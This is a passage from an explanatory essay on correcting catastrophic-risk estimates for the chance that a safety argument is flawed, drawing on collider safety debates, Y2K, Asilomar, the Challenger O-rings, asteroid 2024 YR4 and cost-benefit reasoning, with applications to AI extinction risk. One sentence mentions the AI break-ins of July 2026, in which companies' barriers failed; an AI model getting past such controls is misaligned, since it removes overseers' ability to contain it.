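Such examples show that experts make mistakes, but not how often. To estimate that, Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract, or withdraw, papers. A study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. It estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious mistakes are probably more common still. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though the sum is simple and a patient's life may depend on it.

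Physicists also miss simple things, though they may be more careful than hospital staff and they have more time to check. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a magnet that failed during a test in 2007 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. Its designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", and so had the engineers who carried out four separate reviews. Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is therefore fairly generous to a long and novel argument.

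### Strangelets and black holes

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, are a good test of the method because physicists have published detailed arguments that the machines will not destroy the Earth. Public worry grew in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek had discussed one possible disaster in a magazine, and although he called it "not plausible", reporters began to ask about it. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the dangers.

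The disaster Wilczek had discussed involved strangelets. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract the positively charged nuclei of ordinary atoms, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the worst case, in which the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth and turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

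In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, argued that a disaster caused by strange matter would require four unlikely things. Large amounts of strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm, their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

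The main fear about the LHC was that it would create a microscopic black hole. This could happen only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger at tiny distances. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has directly observed that radiation. If the theory of Hawking radiation were wrong, a black hole might remain inside the Earth and grow.

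Defenders of the colliders answered both fears by pointing to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

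But the comparison is imperfect, because a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies onward at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may be slow enough to stay on Earth. A fast strangelet might break apart before it could do any damage, and a fast black hole without an electric charge might pass straight through the Earth. So the Earth could have survived billions of cosmic rays and still be in danger from a collider.

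Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that ten years of experiments at RHIC had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth.

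All three had posts at CERN, the European laboratory that was building the LHC. Johnson notes that CERN could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes their reassurance somewhat more credible. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so it would not have welcomed a finding that such collisions were dangerous.

### The flaws Kent found

The physicist Adrian Kent showed that both groups had misunderstood their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at their limit of 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) reports that the first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

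Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

Kent argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a risk limit that allowed for an expected 120 deaths was not reassuring enough by itself. The most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven review allowed for an expected 60,000. These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero.

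After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed their reassuring descriptions of the limits. They wrote that they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable, and that their case rested mainly on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets could not form. Kent accepted this as a scientific answer but objected that the government had relied partly on the original version when it authorised the experiments. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked for authorisation again.

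The limits also depended on assumptions that might be wrong. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) points out that the Moon's survival gives a useful limit only if collisions involving iron, which is common on the Moon, are a good substitute for RHIC's collisions between gold nuclei. The argument from exploding stars assumes that strangelets survive in space until a star forms. A strangelet that decayed after a day would never reach a star, but it might have time to start destroying the Earth.

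Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is 150,000 times the upper limit the argument put on the risk over ten years.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if most planets like it had been destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ord and colleagues cite this as proof that experts can miss an important flaw. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they still found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the limit Dar and colleagues had calculated.

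Kent also made a mistake that didn't affect his argument. His 2003 paper, which was about careless risk estimates, accidentally doubled the most cautious of the Brookhaven limits, and he corrected it only in 2015, after a query from Johnson. Mistakes are common, but most of them don't overturn the conclusion that an experiment is safe.

### A safety argument in layers

The case that black holes made in a collider would be safe became stronger because physicists stopped relying on a single argument. In 1999, they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate by Hawking radiation, which a leading expert on such radiation questioned the next year. CERN then commissioned further work.

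The result was a long analysis by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They begin with the reasons for expecting black holes to vanish almost immediately, including some that don't depend on Hawking's original derivation. They then suppose that all these reasons are wrong. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, and matter slows charged objects. Cosmic rays would therefore have left many of them inside the Earth and the Sun, which have both survived for billions of years.

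The remaining danger is a black hole that loses its charge but doesn't evaporate. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory that allows this, but they examine it anyway. How fast the black hole would grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, it would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth before the Sun dies. If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, but astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance.

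Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption that made the danger look greater wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. This protects the argument against wrong measurements but not against mistakes in the reasoning.

Several arguments are much safer than one if they fail independently. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only once in a million times. But arguments that share assumptions may fail together. Suppose that, once the first had failed, the second had a 20% chance of failing, and that the third had a 20% chance if both of the others had failed:

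0.01 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but didn't think it was enough. For illustration, they supposed that the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought CERN needed to justify believing it was that low.

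CERN started the LHC in 2008 without answering that question. The lack of any disaster since then is good evidence against a large, immediate danger. It can't show whether the right figure in 2008 was one in a million or one in a billion, since a disaster was unlikely in either case. A more powerful machine also needs its own analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's planned energy.

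### How a court could judge the experts

Opponents of the LHC asked courts to stop it. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that no court had ruled on whether the machine was dangerous. If one had, the judge would have faced an argument that few people outside particle physics could check.

Johnson thinks judges should not rely on the experts' probabilities in such cases. Almost everyone qualified to assess the LHC works with CERN or knows people who do. The assessment may also depend on facts the experiment is supposed to discover, such as whether extra dimensions exist. And the probabilities can be much smaller than the chance of a mistake in calculating them. In a talk, Mangano put the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes at below 1 in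 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident of having made no mistake.

Using the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected, Johnson suggests that a safety assessment might have a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and treats this as roughly the upper limit on the total risk. This limit is correct but not very useful, because the risk would be that high only if every flaw led to certain destruction.

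Johnson gives better advice about what to examine instead. A judge can ask who employs the experts, what they would lose if the experiment stopped, and how much of their argument depends on personal judgement. Bias can affect dozens of choices about data and assumptions more easily than it can change a short sum. CERN's record gives some cause for suspicion. Its chief scientist said officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small, and John Ellis, who helped write the 2008 safety review, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

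Johnson would also compare the experts' confidence with what they say about other subjects. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from the LHC but warned that financial experts overlook unlikely disasters and have conflicts of interest. The contrast is worth a judge's attention, but it may be justified, because physicists can check some of their claims against billions of years of cosmic rays, a kind of record that financial experts lack.

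These questions help a judge decide how much to trust an argument, and whether to demand a second one from people with no stake in the result, but they don't produce a probability. Kent, like Ord and colleagues, recommends having one team make the case for safety and another attack it.

### How much the correction matters

The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. It has to be estimated, and a small change in how people do that can change the answer enormously. Suppose someone estimated it for the Brookhaven physicists' argument by giving each of their four conditions for a dangerous strangelet a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones held. The chance of disaster would be 1 in 10,000, but at 1% each it would be 1 in 100 million. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the expected loss would be 600 deaths in the first case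 and 0.06 in the second.

Jaffe and colleagues give a good reason to choose a low figure. The loopholes in the argument from the Moon would only remove one piece of evidence that strangelets don't form, without making them any more likely to form. A mistake in the physics that rules strangelets out would be much more worrying. A single figure for "flawed" covers both cases, so it helps to ask what kind of flaw is likely and what it would change.

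The formula could also make any fear look serious. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a critic might multiply a small chance of error by billions of lives and conclude that people should never drop pencils. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows how a falling pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two fears cancel out. Strangelets and black holes are different because physicists can describe how they might cause harm, even if each step is improbable. Anyone who uses the formula to support a fear should have to describe such a mechanism.

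Ord and colleagues may of course be wrong themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are, and that the reader should simply have accepted the report's one in a billion. The other 10% still supports one in a million:

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

That is one in ten million, about a hundred times the reported figure.

The correction matters most when the reported figure is extreme. This table uses the same assumptions as the original example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is.

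| Reported chance of disaster | Corrected chance |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The corrected figure always lies between the reported one and the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, so the correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. In the last row, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

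Most published estimates for AI are far higher than one in a billion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would hardly change them. But arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than the physics of colliders. If Carlsmith's argument for 5% had a 20% chance of being flawed, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 4%, if a flaw meant there was no danger, to 24%, if it meant certain disaster. To choose a figure in that range, readers have to estimate how likely they would think disaster was if they had never seen the argument.

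The formula is more useful against extreme confidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but admits a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The sceptic's own figures then imply about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate. Now suppose someone else is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but admits a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of extinction if it is:

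0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 81%

An 81% chance of extinction is still appalling, but humanity's chance of survival has risen from 1% to 19%.

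## What past warnings about technology can teach

For about a century, people have predicted that some new technology would end civilisation, and none has. Many people now doubt the latest warning before hearing the argument for it. Ben Landau-Taylor makes this case at length in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026).

Landau-Taylor dates the fear to the end of the First World War. In 1932, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. After 1945, people feared nuclear explosions, then lasting fallout, then a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities would block the sunlight. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of exhausted resources and a poisoned planet. People next feared global warming,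 and now they fear AI.

According to Landau-Taylor, these fears develop in much the same way. Scholars show that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. This step from "possible in principle" to "soon" is the weak one. Journalists and activists leave out the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

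In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls AI the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis contrasts this with the 7 million people Covid-19 killed in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer to the truth than Lewis suggests.

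The two sceptics also disagree about nuclear war, the most important case. Lewis thinks it did threaten humanity's existence, and that countries reduced the danger by dismantling weapons. Landau-Taylor thinks it could kill a hundred million people and the survivors would still rebuild. No such war has tested either view. If a nuclear war never happens, that doesn't disprove a warning about what one would do, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's warning can't be disproved until somebody builds a superintelligence. Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor says, for example, that cities lost their smog after wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s.

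### What fifty failures would prove

Suppose a historian nevertheless finds 50 clear predictions that technology would end civilisation, all of them wrong. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for such records, now called the rule of succession:

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

(0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) = 1/52, or about 2%

Laplace assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown frequency, and that every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the record. A record of 50 failures in a row makes low frequencies more believable than high ones. Such a record would have a probability of about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if these predictions came true 10% of the time, but about 36% if they came true 2% of the time. Averaging all the possible frequencies, with more weight on those that fit the record better, gives a 1 in 52 chance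 that the next prediction will come true.

The failed warnings are a good reason not to believe every prediction of catastrophe, but they don't make the risk in the next one negligible. Two per cent is about five times the median probability that superforecasters gave in 2022 for human extinction from AI, although civilisation could also end without everyone dying.

The estimate depends on what the historian counts as a past warning. Landau-Taylor describes about eight fears that gripped the public before AI. If all eight proved unfounded, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 10 chance of coming true. Counting 998 failed warnings in books and speeches would give 1 in 1,000, but many of them would repeat the same fear. The rule also starts from a 50% chance before any cases are counted, which is far too high for the end of civilisation. A lower starting figure would reduce the final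 estimate.

The rule also assumes that the cases are alike. Fifty mistaken predictions about running out of metals would be weak evidence about the danger of an engineered virus, and none of the earlier technologies could design its own successor. Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that each prediction deserves judgement on its technical merits. The record is therefore most useful as a starting point. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 52, then finds evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, should raise the estimate to about 9%.

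### Nobody survives to record an extinction

A historian's list of past warnings could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no historian would be left to add it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw, called survivorship bias, in arguments that catastrophe is unlikely because the Earth has survived so far.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets that each face 50 dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About five planets would survive, and historians on all five would find 50 failed predictions of extinction and no correct ones. On another 1,000 planets, each danger has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. About 951 would survive, and their historians would find the same record. A historian who knew that both groups existed could reason that nearly all surviving historians live in the safer group. Philosophers disagree about whether people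 on Earth, who don't know of any other inhabited planets, may reason in the same way.

Smaller disasters leave survivors who can describe what happened. The war Baldwin warned of came, and by Landau-Taylor's estimate it killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Warnings of limited disasters, and accidents that nearly happened, can therefore teach more than a list of times the world didn't end.

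### Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant many computers were going to mistake 2000 for 1900. Forecasts ranged from billing errors to the collapse of power and transport. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion. Nothing collapsed when 2000 arrived, but some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked badly for a while.

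The committee judged that the Y2K spending had been necessary. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credited media hype with prompting late repairs that may have prevented serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted, because countries that had done little also came through almost unharmed. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, and one of the faults an Australian government report found there was a wrong date on a Slovenian magazine.

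The Senate committee admitted this was a surprise. It suggested that the latecomers had made hurried repairs in the last two months, copied other countries' solutions and kept staff ready to run equipment by hand. That may explain part of their luck, and some also relied less on computers, but the explanation is harder to believe for all of Italy. The committee had pressed for action and Quiggin had written sceptical columns before the date, so both had reputations to defend. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems. The software fault was real, but the fear of general collapse was probably a false alarm.

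Some evidence that the Y2K risk had been overestimated arrived before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Consultants had also expected about a third of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, but Quiggin found no reports of critical systems failing. He thinks governments could by then have left most systems alone and repaired any that broke. That approach is sensible for a payroll program, but not for a failure that can't be reversed.

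### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters and put it into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. They had no evidence that this would happen and no good way to estimate the chance. Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying kinds of work.

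About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the suspected danger. Biologists could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that could not live outside them, and the participants advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the experiments multiplied and nobody fell ill. By 1982, people with diabetes could use insulin made by engineered bacteria.

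The original fear about recombinant DNA now looks exaggerated, at least for ordinary experiments, and the evidence is better than for Y2K. Y2K had a single deadline, so it is hard to tell whether the repairs prevented disaster or there was little danger to begin with. The biologists loosened their rules step by step, and accidents did not become more common, as they should have if the rules had been preventing frequent disasters. This is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because few people did them. Most people at Asilomar also wanted to get back to work, so they were not neutral judges of how much caution was enough.

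### The Challenger O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. After several flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of the rings, which the design did not allow for. Managers claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, disputed this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

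Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts how engineers tried to prevent the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Roger Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but gave way when NASA officials objected. One official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

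NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of past solid-fuel rockets was closer to the engineers' estimate, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate of each rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

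The managers also relied on a track record, since the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record barely helped to choose between the two estimates. Feynman likened such reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Big Think recounts that NASA stopped flights for more than two years after the accident and lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

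Every shuttle flight before Challenger brought its crew home, but some returned with eroded O-rings. The erosion was a warning, and a count of successes and failures leaves such warnings out. The AI break-ins of July 2026 were similar in that the companies' barriers did not work as designed and no catastrophe followed. But the shuttle engineers knew how a failed O-ring would destroy a shuttle, whereas nobody has shown that a worse break-in would lead to anything like extinction.

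### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to severely damage the area it hit, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would strike the Earth on 22 December 2032 (ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025)). A month later the chance passed 1%, the point at which astronomers had agreed to notify the United Nations. They sent their first formal warning two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

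According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimated chance that the asteroid would hit Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, NASA's highest ever for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.004% before the end of the month. In February 2026, observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out a remaining 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon (ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026)).

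A sound method often produces a chance of impact that rises and then drops to zero, so this pattern doesn't show that the astronomers panicked. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth lies on that line. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. Further observations shorten the line again, and the Earth will usually turn out to lie beyond its end, so the chance drops to zero. About one in 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% should hit.

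Astronomers had prepared the public for this. They grade asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3. Space.com's *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* quotes the standard description of that level, which already stated that new observations would most likely return the asteroid to level 0. AI has no equivalent. When OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, it was grading its own product on its own scale, and no observation could settle the question within a month.

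### How many alarms were false?

Critics of regulation have published long lists of supposed false alarms. For their 2013 European Environment Agency review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases from books, articles, websites and interviews, and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger was not real.

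| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

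The swine flu alarm began when 12 soldiers in New Jersey caught a strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the vaccinations after 107 reported cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, which the vaccine may have caused. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Hansen and Tickner point out that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. The other false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

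Hansen and Tickner's finding of four false alarms among 88 cases cannot show that false alarms are rare, as they conclude, because they started with cases that critics had complained about rather than a random selection of warnings. Their definition also keeps the number low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count because no government restricted it. If all 11 alarms without government action were groundless, there would be 15 false alarms, and some of the 32 unsettled cases may also prove false. The review does show that people who cry "false alarm" are often wrong, since almost a third of their examples were real dangers, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer.

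### What the better warnings had in common

In the four main cases, from Y2K to the asteroid, the most accurate warnings described a specific possible failure and its cause. Boisjoly could point to a rubber seal and a temperature, and programmers to the line of code that would get a date wrong, whereas people who predicted general collapse had to assume that failures would spread from one system to the next. An ITWeb column argues that apocalyptic talk about AI likewise makes repairable faults look beyond human control. That is a fair warning about language, but people disagree about whether anyone could repair a superintelligence in time.

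The better judges also changed their estimates when evidence came in. Astronomers did so within days, and the biologists within a few years. NASA's managers saw the eroded O-rings and loosened their standard for acceptable damage instead of raising their estimate of the risk. Expertise helped less consistently. The engineers who knew the boosters best were right to be afraid, but the leading experts on gene splicing were probably too worried at first.

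Four cases are far too few to prove that these features identify sound warnings. Only one ended in disaster, and all four are famous partly because they make good lessons. None involved a danger that could have killed everyone, except perhaps the DNA fear in its most extreme version. Ehrlich also described a mechanism and gave a date, and he was wrong. Even if some feature had identified the right answer in all four cases, Laplace's rule would give it only a 5 in 6 chance of doing so in a similar fifth case.

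## Weighing probability against severity and cost

The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, a principle Price sums up as "big bang, low bar." A 1% chance of losing a space shuttle is a good reason to delay a launch, even though a 1% chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic.

### A low bar for taking a danger seriously

Price bases the principle on the unequal harm done by two kinds of mistake, using examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) explain that emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because a needless blood test does little harm, while sending home someone with a failing heart can be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof falls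 on the side whose mistake would do more harm. Price argues that if AI might kill everyone, the burden falls on those who want to disregard the danger.

That is his reply to *Nature*'s editorial against "fearmongering narratives". He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with as much certainty as the stakes require, and that even expert sceptics should first estimate the chance that they are wrong. He doesn't claim that the danger is real. He also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, since regulators will have to deal with both.

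Price suggests aviation's rate of serious accidents as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights.

It's unclear whether the benchmark's equivalent of one flight is one AI model, one year or the whole technology. The figure also ignores the severity of the outcome, which the principle was meant to take into account. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 deaths, while the same chance of losing a plane with 200 people on board is an expected loss of 0.00002 deaths. And nobody could show that AI meets the standard, because a single safety argument with even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw can't support a figure of 1 in 10 million. The comparison does show that the usual estimates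 for AI, several per cent, are far above any risk airline passengers would accept.

A danger can be worth investigating even when it doesn't justify costly action. Doctors test almost everyone who has chest pain but operate on very few. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe could easily justify paying researchers to study the danger without justifying the closure of an industry. To choose between those responses, a government has to know what each would cost and how much safer it would make people.

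### When an action is worth its cost

An action is worth its cost if:

cut in probability × loss > cost

American agencies that write safety rules value a life at roughly $10 million. At that price, the loss from human extinction, counting only people alive today, would be:

8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. Dividing the cost of a programme by this loss gives the smallest cut in probability that would justify it:

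$10 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 1 in 8 million

$1 trillion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 1 in 80,000

A precaution should be judged by how much it would reduce the danger, not by how large the danger is. Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that a catastrophic risk justifies no spending if nothing can reduce it. Even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should oppose a trillion-dollar treaty that every country would ignore. But someone who puts it at 0.1% could support a $10 billion research programme that would remove a hundredth of the danger, since this would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

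The rule also applies to each additional sum spent. Suppose the first $10 billion of a trillion-dollar programme would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, and the other $990 billion would cut it by only another 1 in a million. The last $990 billion fails the test even though the programme as a whole passes, so a sensible government would stop after the first $10 billion.

Some actions could make things worse, as a ban might if it drove research into secret laboratories. Suppose a $1 trillion ban has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is 1 in 100,000, which is too small to justify the cost. A supporter who counted only the chance of success would wrongly conclude that the ban was well worth the money.

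### What is a life worth when everyone is at risk?

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists calculate the value of a life from small risks, by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety or by observing which jobs they take. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job that carries an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million in total and, on average, one of them will die. The resulting value is $10 million per life, although no worker agreed to certain death for that sum.

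Multiplying that $10 million by everyone on Earth is questionable. The total, $80 quadrillion, is about 700 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Parson notes that the value people put on their lives is steady only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. The figure is also American, and people in poor countries would pay less for safety because they have less money, not because their lives matter less.

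These doubts are less serious for small cuts in risk. Spending $1 trillion to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000 means paying $125 per person to remove a 1 in 80,000 chance of death, and the $10 million figure comes from trades of this kind. The calculation becomes unreliable when the cut is large, such as removing a 10% danger, or when the money would have to come from people who can't spare $125.

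Richard Posner, an American judge, made a calculation of this kind in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He thought people care less about very unlikely dangers, so for risks below one in a million he reduced the value of a life about a hundredfold, to $50,000. He counted 6 billion deaths and doubled the total to allow for future lives, which gave a loss of $600 trillion. Johnson objected that a life doesn't lose value because it is less likely to end. A smaller probability already makes the expected loss smaller, so reducing the value of the life as well counts the low probability twice.

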